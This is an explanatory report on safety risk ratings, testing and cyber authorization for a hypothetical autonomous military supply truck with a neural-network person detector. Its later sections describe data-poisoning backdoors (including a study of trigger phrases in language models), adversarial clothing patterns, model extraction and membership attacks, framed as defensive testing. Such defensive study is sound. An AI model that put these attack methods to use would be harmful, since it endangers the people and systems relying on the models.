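The numerical values come from an appendix that is guidance only. A program may use others, but it has to document them and decide what they are probabilities of. Suppose a truck encounters fifty people a day, and each encounter has slightly less than a one in a million chance of killing someone. The risk per encounter is Improbable and therefore Medium. Over a ten-year life, however, the truck would have about 182,500 encounters and about a one in six chance of causing at least one death, which makes the same risk Frequent, and therefore High, when it is measured per truck. In its safety rules for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a centre of wind tunnels and engine test cells, the Air Force (2026) calls hazard probability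 "without meaning unless it is attached to a specific exposure period".

The probability levels also limit what testing can achieve. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 runs without a failure support a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 1,000 per encounter, which only just reaches the Remote level. Reaching Improbable by testing alone would take 3 million such runs, and even then a hazard that could kill someone would still be rated a Medium risk.

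Someone must accept any remaining risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to it. In major programs, the program manager can accept Medium and Low risks, a program executive officer accepts Serious ones, and the service's acquisition executive accepts High ones. A user representative must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

### Why software is rated differently

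A manufacturer can use the record of thousands of similar brake hoses to estimate how often one bursts, but software is usually specific to one application and does not wear out. The Department of Defense therefore states in the standard that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be derived from historical data. Analysts who draw fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine into an accident) typically set the probability of software failure to 1, according to a presentation published by NDIA, an American defence industry association.

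For software, the standard replaces probability with a control category, which describes how much the software controls and whether anything else could prevent the accident. The category and the severity together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5:

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, and nothing else can reliably step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
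| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in; or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator who need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
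| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that matters for safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, meaning the analysis and testing that the program must do:

| Index | Required work | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
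| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed that the software does not affect safety | None |

An index of 1 means that the program has to put the most effort into checking the software, not that the design is unacceptable. The extra work is supposed to remove faults and raise confidence, although nobody can convert the work into a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini complained that the profession has little evidence of how well its recommended practices work, and their complaint applies here too.

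On the truck, braking for a person is the function to rate. It includes both the detector and the ordinary software that acts on the detector's score, so a developer can't lower the rating by arguing that the detector only supplies information. Failure could kill someone, so the severity is catastrophic. If nothing else can stop the truck in time, the control category and the index are both 1.

The developer could put the function in category 2 only if the soldier at the console had time to step in. Even then the index would remain 1, because the standard requires the same rigor in both categories when a failure could kill.

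### What each task means for a neural network

The standard treats both a program's instructions and its data as software. It therefore applies to a detector's learned parameters.

Requirements analysis starts with a sentence such as "the truck shall stop for people", which is too vague to test. Engineers have to specify which people, in what postures, at what distances, and in what light and weather. They also have to set a tolerable miss rate per encounter. At 10 metres per second, for example, the truck covers 5 metres during a half-second processing delay and another 10 while braking, so the detector must detect people from at least 15 metres away. The requirements should also state what the truck does outside these conditions, such as slowing to walking pace in fog. For a learned component, they also cover the training data, because a requirement to detect crouching people achieves little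 if the training images contain none.

"Architecture" can mean the layers of the neural network or the arrangement of parts in the truck, and safety engineers care mostly about the second. They trace the path from the camera through the detector and the score threshold to the brakes, and ask what happens if each step fails. If the detector crashes and sends no score, does the truck keep driving or stop? If the camera freezes, would the system detect that the images have stopped changing? Engineers can answer these questions without understanding the network's learned parameters, so this analysis works almost as well for a neural network as for conventional software.

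In conventional software, the design explains how the program will meet its requirements. The nearest equivalent for the detector is its training plan, which specifies the model, the objective function, the rules for dividing the data, and the method for setting the threshold. A reviewer could find a bad choice in the plan, such as an objective function that penalizes false alarms too heavily. But the plan does not determine what the detector will learn, so approving it gives a reviewer much weaker grounds for confidence than approving the design of a braking rule.

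Code analysis is the task that fits worst. The detector depends on a good deal of ordinary code, including the scripts that train it, the tools that convert it for the truck's computer and the program that prepares each camera image. Reviewers can read all of this code and may find serious faults. For example, if the program on the truck swaps the red and blue channels, the detector will receive images unlike any in its training. The services' specialists already have procedures for this work. The *JSSSEH Implementation Guide* (2018), from the services' joint group of software safety authorities (JS-SSA), includes steps for tracing each safety requirement to the architecture, hazards and implementation, followed by a safety analysis of the code.

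That tracing ends at the learned parameters, which nobody can match to individual requirements. A program could record the code analysis as complete because reviewers have read all the code, or as incomplete because they have not analysed the part that detects whether a person is there. The second is more honest, but the program manager would then have to pay for further work or ask the acquisition executive to accept a High risk. A service can approve tailored tables that replace code analysis with other tasks, but the standard's guidance is that tailoring should match or exceed the original rigor. Nobody has shown that any substitute does so for a large neural network.

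Safety testing therefore has to carry more of the weight. The standard suggests several kinds of test, and most of them transfer easily to the truck:

- In failure tests, testers cover the lens, freeze the image or cut the power to the detector.
- In out-of-bounds tests, they present glare or darkness beyond the specified limits.
- In interface tests, they check that a high score really does apply the brakes, and how quickly.
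- In regression tests, they repeat earlier tests after a change.

For conventional software, engineers can sometimes limit regression tests to the functions that a change affects. Retraining a detector can alter its response to any image, so engineers have no obvious tests that they can safely skip.

### Adding an independent stopping sensor

Suppose the engineers add a laser scanner with a direct connection to the brakes. It stops the truck for any object taller than 30 centimetres within 12 metres, whatever the detector reports. Because an independent mechanism can now intervene, the detector's control category moves from 1 to 2, but its criticality index stays at 1.

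The braking function would have to qualify for category 3 to reach an index of 2. Category 3 requires several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition and, if the software issues commands, something other than the software to complete them. The second requirement is a problem for emergency braking because the vehicle travels farther while the system waits for confirmation. Reaching category 3 would remove only the code analysis, which is the task that contributes least for a neural network.

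The scanner makes more difference once testers find a defect. The standard includes example criteria for rating a known software defect by the number of independent interlocks or human actions that still stand between it and a catastrophic or critical accident:

| Safeguards remaining | Risk from the defect |
|---|---|
| None | High |
| One | Serious |
| Two | Medium |
| Three | Low |

If the detector misses people who crouch at dusk, the scanner reduces the risk from High to Serious. A soldier who could reliably stop the truck in time would reduce it to Medium.

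In the main risk matrix, the benefit of using two devices depends on whether they fail together. Suppose the detector misses one person in 100 and the scanner misses one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both devices miss the same person once in 100,000 encounters, which is Remote, and the risk of a death falls from High to Serious. Now suppose the scanner fails only in thick dust, which also blinds the detector's camera. The individual failure rates are unchanged, but both devices now miss the same person once in 1,000 encounters, which is Occasional, and the risk is High again. Separate tests of the detector and the scanner would give the same results in both cases. The test team has to run both devices together in dust, rain and poor light and count the joint misses to tell the cases apart.

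The scanner also needs its own rating, because it acts alone whenever the detector fails. But its program is short enough for reviewers to read, so adding it means that much of the safety case depends on code they can analyze rather than on the detector, whose code is hard to analyze. Runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches control to a simpler component, is based on the same reasoning. However, the scanner will also stop the truck for bushes, and a convoy that keeps stopping may be in more danger from an enemy.

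### Safety releases and safety confirmations

Before developmental testing is complete, someone has to decide whether it is safe to let soldiers near the truck. The Army uses two documents for such decisions, both issued by the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is independent of the program manager. The other services have their own procedures and terms.

A safety release allows soldiers to train on, operate or maintain a system for a particular test. It lists the remaining hazards, the limits that apply and the precautions the unit should take. The release for a first trial of the supply truck might limit the speed to 5 metres per second, require a safety driver in the cab and forbid anyone to walk in front of the truck.

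The command needs enough data to show that soldiers will be safe within those limits. Earlier tests without soldiers would have to establish that the emergency stop works, the brakes hold on the steepest slope and the truck stops when it loses its radio link. The trial can go ahead even if the detector still misses too many people for normal use, provided that the safety driver and the rules of the trial protect everyone present. If the contract includes the standard's task on test participation, the contractor helps to prepare the release by identifying the event's hazards, recommending extra precautions and specifying which protective measures the test will check.

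The standard defines the risk of a test event for a specific hardware and software configuration. So if the developers install a retrained detector the night before the trial, the command has to decide whether the release is still valid.

A safety confirmation supports a larger decision, such as starting production or fielding the system. The command uses it to tell the program manager and the deciding official whether the system meets its safety requirements, what hazards and operating limits remain, and whether more testing is necessary. The confirmation cannot rely on the safety driver and speed limit from the first trial, because the truck will not have them in service. It therefore needs results for each hazard across the full range of intended speeds, terrain, weather and light, with the production version of the detector and ordinary soldiers at the console.

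The confirmation then informs materiel release, the Army's process for approving equipment for issue to soldiers. Mutuel explained in the 2024 presentation *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* that materiel release involves separate certifications of safety, suitability and supportability. The safety certification covers only the intended use and environment.

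Under the same task, the contractor analyses after each test whether the protective measures worked, looks for new hazards and updates the database. A trial without accidents may still raise a risk rating. For example, if the safety driver had to brake six times for people the detector missed, the detector did worse than the program had assumed.

### Data as safety evidence

Safety engineers rarely need to examine the files developers used to write conventional software, but they do need to examine the data used to develop a learned component, because gaps in that data can become hazards. In the AI test guidebook, the Department of Defense expects safety engineers to verify that the program has adequately reduced any hazard caused by the data's poor coverage or representativeness.

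Coverage means having enough examples, with enough variety, of every case that the model should handle. Representativeness means that the mix of examples matches the mix in use. The two often conflict. If 2% of the people the truck encounters are crouching, a representative test of 1,000 encounters would include only 20 of them. Even if the detector found all 20, the team could say with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 14% of crouching people. With 300 crouching people and no misses, the bound would fall to about 1%, but the test would no longer be representative.

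The team can test each group separately and weight the results by each group's share of the people the detector will encounter. If crouching people make up 2% of that population, and the detector misses 10% of them and 0.1% of everyone else, its overall miss rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%. Crouching people account for two-thirds of those misses, which the overall rate doesn't show. A certifier also needs to know where the 2% came from, since the share might be 20% near a firing range.

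The team can check coverage by counting the images for each combination of conditions. Four postures, five levels of light, four kinds of weather and three distances make 240 combinations, and some will usually have no images. The team can then collect more images, restrict the truck's use or record the gap as a hazard. Even if every combination has images, the assurance is only partial, because the count covers only the conditions the team thought of. It would not reveal a lack of images of people carrying ladders, for example, if nobody had thought to include them.

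The guidebook also lists matters that reviewers should examine when they verify and validate the data and the model. For the truck, they lead to questions such as these:

| Matter to examine | A question for the truck |
|---|---|
| Collection and conditioning of data | Did the cameras match those on the truck, in height, angle and quality? |
| Transformation and normalization | Does the truck process each image exactly as the training program did? |
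| Synthetic data and filled-in values | Do results on computer-generated snow agree with results on real snow? |
| Separation into training, validation and test sets | Do images from one drive appear in more than one set? |
| Protection against overfitting (learning details of the examples that don't generalize) | Does performance hold up on roads that were absent from training? |
| Alignment of the training objective with the mission | Does it penalize a missed person more heavily than an unnecessary stop? |
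| Techniques for robustness | Did they improve the worst results, or only the average? |

To answer these questions, testers need access to the data and training records, which a program can secure only by writing that access into the contract. Developers' summaries, known as data cards and model cards, can help testers decide where to look, but they will omit any gaps in the data that the developers overlooked.

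Some safety specialists would analyze the dataset itself for hazards. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, a presentation of personal views, lists possible new analyses such as a data hazard assessment and a "data FMEA". (An FMEA, or failure modes and effects analysis, examines how each part can fail and what would follow.) The hazard causes Green lists include missing scenarios, rare examples, wrong labels and training that optimizes for the wrong thing. An engineer could enter each of these in the hazard database with a test to check it, as they would for a worn brake pad. Green also warns that system safety staff lack an understanding of machine learning, so a program might adopt these analyses but have nobody who can do them well.

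### The soldier at the console

The truck's developers may count the soldier as a safeguard, but putting a button on a console does not show that the soldier can press it in time. According to the AI test guidebook, safety engineers must assess the workload a system places on its operator, the operator's fatigue and training, and the response times that safety-critical actions require.

Suppose a person first becomes visible on the soldier's screen when the truck is 40 metres away and moving at 10 metres per second. The truck needs 10 metres to stop, so the brake command has to arrive within 3 seconds. If the video and the command each take half a second to travel, the soldier has 2 seconds to notice the person and press the button.

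That might be enough for someone who watches one truck. A soldier who watches four, looking at each screen for 2 seconds in turn, sees each truck only a quarter of the time. Even if the soldier needs only 1 second to react once the right screen is in view, the command will be in time for only three people in eight. A test with one truck per soldier would not have revealed this problem.

Testers therefore have to reproduce the real workload, including the number of trucks, the length of the shift, the radio traffic and the false alarms. The slowest responses matter more than the average. If the average response takes 1.5 seconds but one in ten takes more than 2 seconds, the soldier fails as a safeguard at least one time in ten.

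The soldier also gets no alarm when help matters most, which is when the detector has missed someone. The detector can sound an alarm when it finds a person, but then the truck is already braking. A fair test needs unannounced dummies that the detector misses, at long and irregular intervals, because volunteers who expect a dummy within ten minutes watch the screen more closely than a soldier does in the sixth hour of an uneventful night. Operators may also trust a system too much or too little, which the guidebook calls automation bias.

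Air Force rules for its Arnold test centre put the probability of human error in safety-critical applications at between 0.001 and 0.1. If a hazard analysis relies on human action for a major reduction in risk, the analyst may not rate the accident as less likely than Occasional. In MIL-STD-882E's matrix, a possible death at that level is a High risk. The rule is local to test facilities and does not bind a truck program, but it shows why a developer would struggle to justify a Remote rating by relying on one soldier with a stop button.

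### Searching for worst cases

Safety authorities also need to know how badly the detector can perform. SERC, a systems engineering research centre, argues in its *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026) that testers should move beyond fixed performance measures and try to disprove safety assumptions. It recommends "optimization-based falsification", in which a search program looks for conditions that make the system fail.

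The search needs a number to minimize. For the truck, it could be the margin, m, the distance left between the truck and the person after an emergency stop:

m = d − vt − v²/10

Here d is the distance in metres at which the detector finds the person, v is the speed in metres per second and t is the processing delay in seconds. At 10 metres per second with a half-second delay, the margin m is d − 15. In a hypothetical first run, the detector finds a standing person at dusk from 28 metres, so the margin is 13 metres. A crouching person reduces d to 19 metres and the margin to 4, so the search concentrates on crouching people and tries different weather. In rain, d falls to 13 metres and the margin to −2, and the truck hits the dummy. The search has found in three runs a failure that a random sample of ordinary encounters might not include for months.

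A result of this kind is hard to place in the risk matrix because it proves that a failure exists but not how often it would happen. The team has to estimate separately how often the truck will meet a crouching person at dusk in rain, perhaps from weather records and patrol logs. The example criteria for software defects are easier to apply because they don't require a frequency. Under these criteria, a defect that can directly cause a death is a High risk, however rare the conditions, unless an independent safeguard remains.

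A team also cannot apply the 3/n formula to a search that finds no failures, because the runs were not chosen at random. Such a search shows only that a particular method, with a particular amount of effort, found no failure. The value of that result depends on how good the method is, which the team can measure, for example, by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the detector and counting how many the search finds.

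### How the services have adapted the method

The Air Force, which maintains MIL-STD-882E, drafted a successor called 882F in January 2021. According to Green, the cover letter described the existing guidance as "woefully lacking" on machine learning and AI, because software safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software. Nondeterminism is only part of the problem, since a trained detector with fixed parameters can give the same output every time for the same image, yet nobody can tell how it works by reading those parameters. The draft was to add a criticality matrix and index for AI, but both were unfinished.

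In February 2021 the Pentagon's standardization officials decided to set up a joint working group to consider whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt a non-government one. Federal law favours non-government standards where they are practical. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reported that the group identified 31 candidates, found one worth a full evaluation and rejected it in December 2022. Among other faults, the rejected standard had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require anyone to accept a risk before people were exposed to it.

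Change 1 followed in September 2023, mainly to add the protection of civilians in military operations. The changes Hales lists do not alter the risk matrix or the software tables. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that by October 2024 a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was presenting them to the voting members. If officials chose to keep the standard, the Air Force would prepare 882F in increments and leave further changes to an 882G. In May 2026 the Air Force's Arnold centre still based its risk rules on 882E with Change 1.

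The Navy's Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which oversees the safety of weapons and explosives, was already looking into AI-specific rules when *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA) of Artificial Intelligence/Machine* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) discussed how to analyse the hazards of learned functions. The same office sponsored fourteen level-of-rigor tasks, which Nagy presented in March 2022. As Green describes them, the tasks cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing, and the confidence that a function needs determines which tasks apply. Each task gives developers questions to answer, and the worked example includes two autonomous robots that deliver a package.

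This approach lets weapon safety reviewers keep the structure they know and change the questions within it. But it has the same weakness as the original, because completing more tasks does not show how often the detector will fail. Navy programs bring their safety evidence to the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, and a shared list of questions could at least make that evidence more consistent. In October 2023 Green still listed AI level-of-rigor tasks only as a possible addition to the joint standard.

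Army aviation has concentrated on the hazard analysis that comes before the software rating. Mutuel, of the safety office at the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, argued that existing analyses define the system too narrowly. An AI-enabled aircraft may work with remote operators, other aircraft, ground troops and command posts, and their interactions can cause an accident even when every part works as designed. Mutuel also identified seven areas of concern in the life of a model, including the choice of safety data, the coverage of training, limits on pruning (removing parts of a model to make it smaller), independence between training and testing, and monitoring after release.

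The office supplements the usual methods with system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. Analysts first identify the losses that commanders, crews, civilians and others want to avoid, then map who or what controls each action. Next they ask how each control action could be unsafe, and finally why that might happen. An action can be unsafe in four ways, which for the truck's brakes might be as follows:

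- The truck does not brake for a person.
- It brakes when it shouldn't, and the truck behind runs into it.
- It brakes too late.
- It releases the brakes too soon, because the person has bent down and the detector no longer reports anyone.

An analysis that concentrates on missed people can easily overlook the second and fourth, neither of which requires a broken part. Each can become a test case. Mutuel reported that when Army aviation applied the method to its planned family of future aircraft, the analysts found missing interfaces and produced test cases that several disciplines could use. The results depend heavily on the team, which needs operators, maintainers, engineers, trainers and an experienced facilitator.

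Mutuel presented STPA as "an avenue but not a complete solution". It can help identify what to test, but it does not provide a tolerable miss rate or a replacement for code analysis. The command planned to address both by adapting its software safety rules, AMCOM Regulation 385-17, including the criteria for severity, control and level of rigor, but it had only begun that work in 2024.

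## How does testing support a security authorization?

The official who decides on the supply truck's authorization to operate starts from a list of security controls, rather than from hazards as a safety authority does. Security controls are protections such as locking an account after repeated wrong passwords, encrypting a radio link or recording who changed a file. Programs build and check this list under the Risk Management Framework (RMF), the Pentagon's process for managing cybersecurity risk. Test results are part of the evidence for the decision, and since February 2026 test teams have had to follow procedures that go well beyond checking the list.

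### From a security category to a signature

The framework has seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. To prepare, the truck's program staff identify the missions it supports, the information it handles and the people responsible for both. They then categorize the system by how much harm would follow if it lost confidentiality (an outsider reads its data), integrity (an outsider changes its data or software) or availability (it does not work when soldiers need it). Integrity matters most for the truck, because an outsider who changes the detector's score threshold could kill someone, while one who reads the fuel gauge does little damage.

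The category determines a starting set of controls, which programs take from CNSSI 1253, a federal instruction for national security systems. The staff tailor the set to the truck and record their reasons in a security plan. Engineers put the controls in place, and an assessor checks them by reading documents, interviewing people or running tests. For example, an assessor could test the control for software and information integrity by replacing the detector's file with an altered copy and seeing whether the truck's computer loads it.

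The findings go into a package for the authorizing official. Any remaining weakness goes into a plan of action and milestones, which lists the planned repairs and their due dates. The official can grant the authorization, grant it with conditions or refuse it. A program that has to connect an unfinished system to a live network for a trial can ask for a narrower interim authorization to test. Once the truck is in service, its staff monitor it and review its controls at least once a year.

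### Why a full set of controls may not protect the mission

A control is a feature of the system, and an attacker may find a way around it. Standard (2025), in *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience*, a presentation from the Pentagon's developmental test office, worked through an invented fleet of emergency vehicles. The analysts in the example scored each way into a vehicle from 1 to 5 for how feasible an attack was, and noted which of three kinds of access control protected it:

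| Way in | Access controls present | Feasibility of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's internal network | Two of three | 4 |
| USB ports on the terminal | None of three | 1 |

The internal network scored badly because it cannot check who sent a message and accepts any that is in a valid format. The USB ports scored well because the builders had disabled them and filled them with epoxy. An assessor who counted access controls would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

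Controls also specify little about timing. In the same example, a vehicle that detects a compromise has 60 seconds to switch to a limited mode. That may be acceptable for a map display, but a supply truck moving at 10 metres per second would cover 600 metres in that time. A later test case in the example has a target of under 5 seconds, during which the truck could still travel nearly 50 metres. A truck with either response time could satisfy a control that calls for monitoring, so someone has to work out the acceptable response time from the mission.

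Finally, an attacker can combine weaknesses that an assessor rated separately. A shared maintenance password, an unlocked port cover and a missing alarm might each look minor, but together they could let a visitor to the depot change the truck's software unnoticed.

The Pentagon has made much the same criticism of its own process. In September 2025 the Department of War announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct and called the previous framework "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes". The new construct has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and emphasizes automation, continuous monitoring and tests informed by real threats. The announcement does not mention AI.

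The new construct replaces less of the Risk Management Framework (RMF) than its announcement suggests. A diagram in the Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* appears to fit the old steps into the new phases, with preparation, categorization and selection under design, assessment under test, and authorization under onboarding. In July 2026 the Department of War's cybersecurity library still listed the RMF instruction, 8510.01. The Pentagon's new test manual, issued five months after the announcement, also refers to RMF decisions throughout. For now, a truck program still needs an RMF authorization, and the main change to its testing comes from the manual.

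### Testing against the mission

The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (DoW Manual 5000.103, 2026) directs the services to require cyber developmental testing before every Risk Management Framework (RMF) authorization decision in a system's life. The program manager must give the authorizing official all current results for each decision on an authorization to operate. A program must still do the tests even if it has completed the RMF paperwork.

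A cyber working group plans the cyber testing. The program manager sets up the group before issuing the first request for proposals, because the contract has to secure whatever the testers will need later, such as design documents, access to the contractor's laboratories and spare parts that they may destroy. According to the Department of War's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, even prototypes need cyber testing if they may eventually connect to military networks.

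The group first describes the attack surface, meaning every point at which an attacker could enter or influence the system. It identifies the functions that the mission or people's safety depends on, and asks intelligence staff what likely enemies can do. The group uses this information in a mission-based cyber risk assessment, where people playing the attackers work through how an attack might unfold and affect the mission with operators, defenders and design engineers. They produce a ranked set of attack scenarios. The testers use these as a guide but can also try other attacks.

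Tests can be cooperative or adversarial. In a cooperative test, the developers share documents and access so the testers can find as many weaknesses as possible. In an adversarial test, the testers imitate a real enemy's methods and try to disrupt the mission, which also shows whether the defenders notice. The Department of War expects programs to use both kinds in a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting, with test teams independent of the developers.

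Several rules in the manual make it harder for a program to avoid unfavorable test results. Testers may not leave out a component just because they already know it will fail. Government staff must at least observe every cyber test that the contractor runs. If the testers cannot break in, they can use a "white card", which lets them start from inside the system. The program still needs to know what would happen after a break-in, because an enemy with two years might succeed where a test team with two weeks failed.

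Testers measure whether the system can prevent, detect and contain an attack, limit the damage, and recover in the time the mission allows. These measures need careful wording. One requirement in Standard's example is to detect suspected attacks "with 95% accuracy". A monitor that never raises an alarm would meet this requirement if 95% of the suspicious events turned out to be harmless.

### One cycle with the truck

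In a hypothetical cycle, the truck's working group marks the maintenance port, the radio, the depot's update server, the camera, the operator's console and the suppliers as possible entry points for an intruder. Braking for people is one of the critical functions. During the risk assessment, an engineer notes that the detector's score threshold is stored in a small settings file, separate from the model. An intruder on the update server could raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, and the truck would then brake only for people the detector scored at 0.95 or higher.

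The testers first check the truck for signs of earlier tampering and measure how it normally performs. At dusk it brakes for a dummy in 57 of 60 approaches. They then run a cooperative test with the developers and find that the truck's computer verifies a digital signature on the model but not on the settings file. (A digital signature is a code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file.)

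The team runs the adversarial test on a closed range, where the manual requires no authorization to operate. The testers spend a week trying to enter a copy of the depot's network and fail, so the test director gives them access with a white card. They then load the altered file. The truck starts normally and the console shows no warning, but the truck brakes in only 21 of 60 approaches.

The engineers add a signature to the settings file and program the truck not to move if the signature does not match. In the second round of tests, the truck rejects altered files in all ten attempts and accepts genuine ones in all ten. It brakes in 58 of 60 approaches, so the repair has not harmed normal braking. Then a tester connects a laptop to the maintenance port and changes the threshold in the computer's memory after the signature check has run. This takes twenty minutes and requires physical access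 to the truck.

The program has no time to redesign the port before the next trial. Its manager records the weakness and a repair date in the plan of action, and sends the results of both rounds to the authorizing official. The official grants authorization on the condition that units lock the port cover and guard parked trucks. The program has to verify its remaining fixes before the last readiness review for operational testing.

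Ten rejected files are fairly strong evidence here because the signature check is short, ordinary code that engineers can read, and it treats every altered file the same way. However, the ten attempts provide no evidence about the maintenance port, which the team found only because someone tried it.

### Poisoned training data

The table of attack surfaces in the Department of War's manual has one entry for AI, which lists three matters to consider: poisoning of training data and model parameters, altered analytics "and other attacks", and model extraction. The manual also describes 26 types of cyber test, but none is specifically for learned components, so the working group has to decide for itself how to test for each threat.

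An attacker who poisons the training data may only want to make the detector worse, and ordinary tests have a good chance of exposing the damage. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and then does what the attacker wants. For example, the truck's training set might contain images of people standing next to a certain roadside marker, all labeled as empty road. The finished detector could then miss people only beside that marker, while finding them in every test image as reliably as a detector trained on clean data.

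*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many poisoned documents such an attack needs. The researchers trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack was unreliable with 100 documents, but 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish when given the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

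If the number of poisoned items that an attacker needs stays roughly constant, as this result suggests, a larger dataset doesn't dilute the attack and gives inspectors more to search. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 250 poisoned items at random, inspectors must examine about 1.2% of the dataset, and they must also recognize the item as poisoned. That sample is 1,200 items out of 100,000, or 120,000 out of 10 million.

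The experiment is limited evidence about the truck because it tested a simple, harmless behaviour in language models that were small by current standards. Poisoning a detector might take more images or fewer.

Programs often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of their own examples. If the examples come from several suppliers, the team should test the model trained on all the data together, as well as any trial models trained on each supplier's data separately. Two suppliers' sets could each contain too few poisoned examples to have an effect but enough together to produce a backdoor, which the separate tests would miss.

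Testers can check the data files against digital fingerprints taken when the data arrived, which reveals later changes but not poison that was already there. They can have independent staff relabel a random sample and count the disagreements. They can also compare the finished detector with one trained without a doubtful source. In the manual's description of threat hunting, testers feed a system large numbers of automatically generated inputs to set off hidden triggers, and a team could adapt this to images. Even if this search finds nothing, the detector may still have a backdoor whose trigger was not among the inputs.

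The manual's list of contract terms covers source code (where applicable), design information and digital models of the system, but it does not name training data or learned parameters. A program manager who copies the list without adding them may lack the access needed to run most of these tests.

### Inputs that deceive the sensors

An attacker outside the truck can change what its camera sees without altering its software. *Adversarial T-shirt!* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a pattern printed on a T-shirt to hide its moving wearer from YOLOv2, an early member of a widely used family of detectors. The reported success rate was 74% when the pattern was added to images by computer and 57% when people wore the shirt. Cloth folds as people walk, and cameras and printers change colours, so a test on edited images gives only a rough idea of what happens on a road.

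The complete system can also resist attacks that fool its detector. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on the traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions, but they did not carry over well to others, and overall success was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they detect. To hide a sign from such a system, an attacker has to prevent the detector from finding it at any point as the car approaches.

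The truck could use a similar memory. Suppose it brakes if the detector finds a person in any of 30 successive images, and a patterned jacket hides its wearer in 90% of images. If the images were independent, the jacket would hide its wearer in all 30 only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). But misses in successive images tend to occur together, so the true figure could be as high as 90%. The team has to measure it by driving the truck at the jacket.

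The trial needs a comparison group because the detector misses some people even without an attack. The team might drive the truck toward a dummy in an ordinary patterned jacket 60 times and toward one in the attack jacket 60 times, in the same light and at the same speeds. If the truck fails to brake 3 times in the first group and 24 times in the second, the attack has raised the miss rate by 35 percentage points. Without the first group, someone could attribute all 24 failures to the dusk.

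If the jacket has no effect, the team has learned that this pattern, made with this much knowledge and effort, failed against this version of the detector. It has not put a limit on the failure rate under attack. The rule that n clean runs support a bound of 3/n applies to random samples, and an enemy does not pick jackets at random. Testers get more from a clean result if they have had full access to the model and plenty of time to design the pattern, since most attackers will have less of both. (Mathematical proofs of robustness can cover every small change of a defined kind, but a jacket is rarely a small change.)

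It is also unclear who should run this test. Cyber testers usually look for ways into computers and networks, but a person in a patterned jacket can attack the system without breaking into either. The manual's AI entry is broad enough to include the jacket under "other attacks", but a working group of network specialists could easily leave it to the safety engineers, who might assume that the cyber team was testing it.

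### Stolen models and compromised suppliers

An enemy with a stolen copy of the detector can try thousands of patterns in private and use only the best one on the road. Stealing a model does not always require breaking into a computer. An attacker can sometimes train an imitation or recover part of the original by sending the model many inputs and recording its answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the complete final layer of two of OpenAI's older models for less than $20 in fees, using the same interface as ordinary customers.

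The truck has no such public interface, so capture is the more likely route. A convoy may have to abandon a damaged truck with the detector still on board. Developmental testers can give specialists a spare truck and measure how long they need to extract the detector's parameters. For a system that answers queries over a network, testers can measure how closely an imitation matches the original after a given number of queries, and check whether the defenders notice the traffic.

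Testers can also check whether a model leaks information about its training data. In a membership attack, someone uses a model's answers to work out whether a particular image was in its training set. If the images came from secret sites, a successful attack could show an enemy where the trucks are likely to operate. Testers can mix training images with similar images that were not used in training, and count how often they can tell them apart. If they do no better than chance, their method has failed, but another might succeed. Similarly, a truck that resists the specialists for a month may not resist a state laboratory for a year. Neither result shows that the copy of the model on the developer's own server is secure.

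Suppliers can introduce any of these weaknesses before the truck's own staff see the product. In Standard's example, the two equipment vendors received the worst possible score, 5 out of 5, for both feasibility and threat. In one of the planned tests, testers send a malicious software update through the normal delivery route, check whether anyone detects it, and then simulate the failure of the affected equipment to see whether the fleet can recover. The truck's testers could run the same test with a tampered detector. A good result would show that the fleet can handle that kind of tampering, but not that the current supplier is honest or has secure computers.

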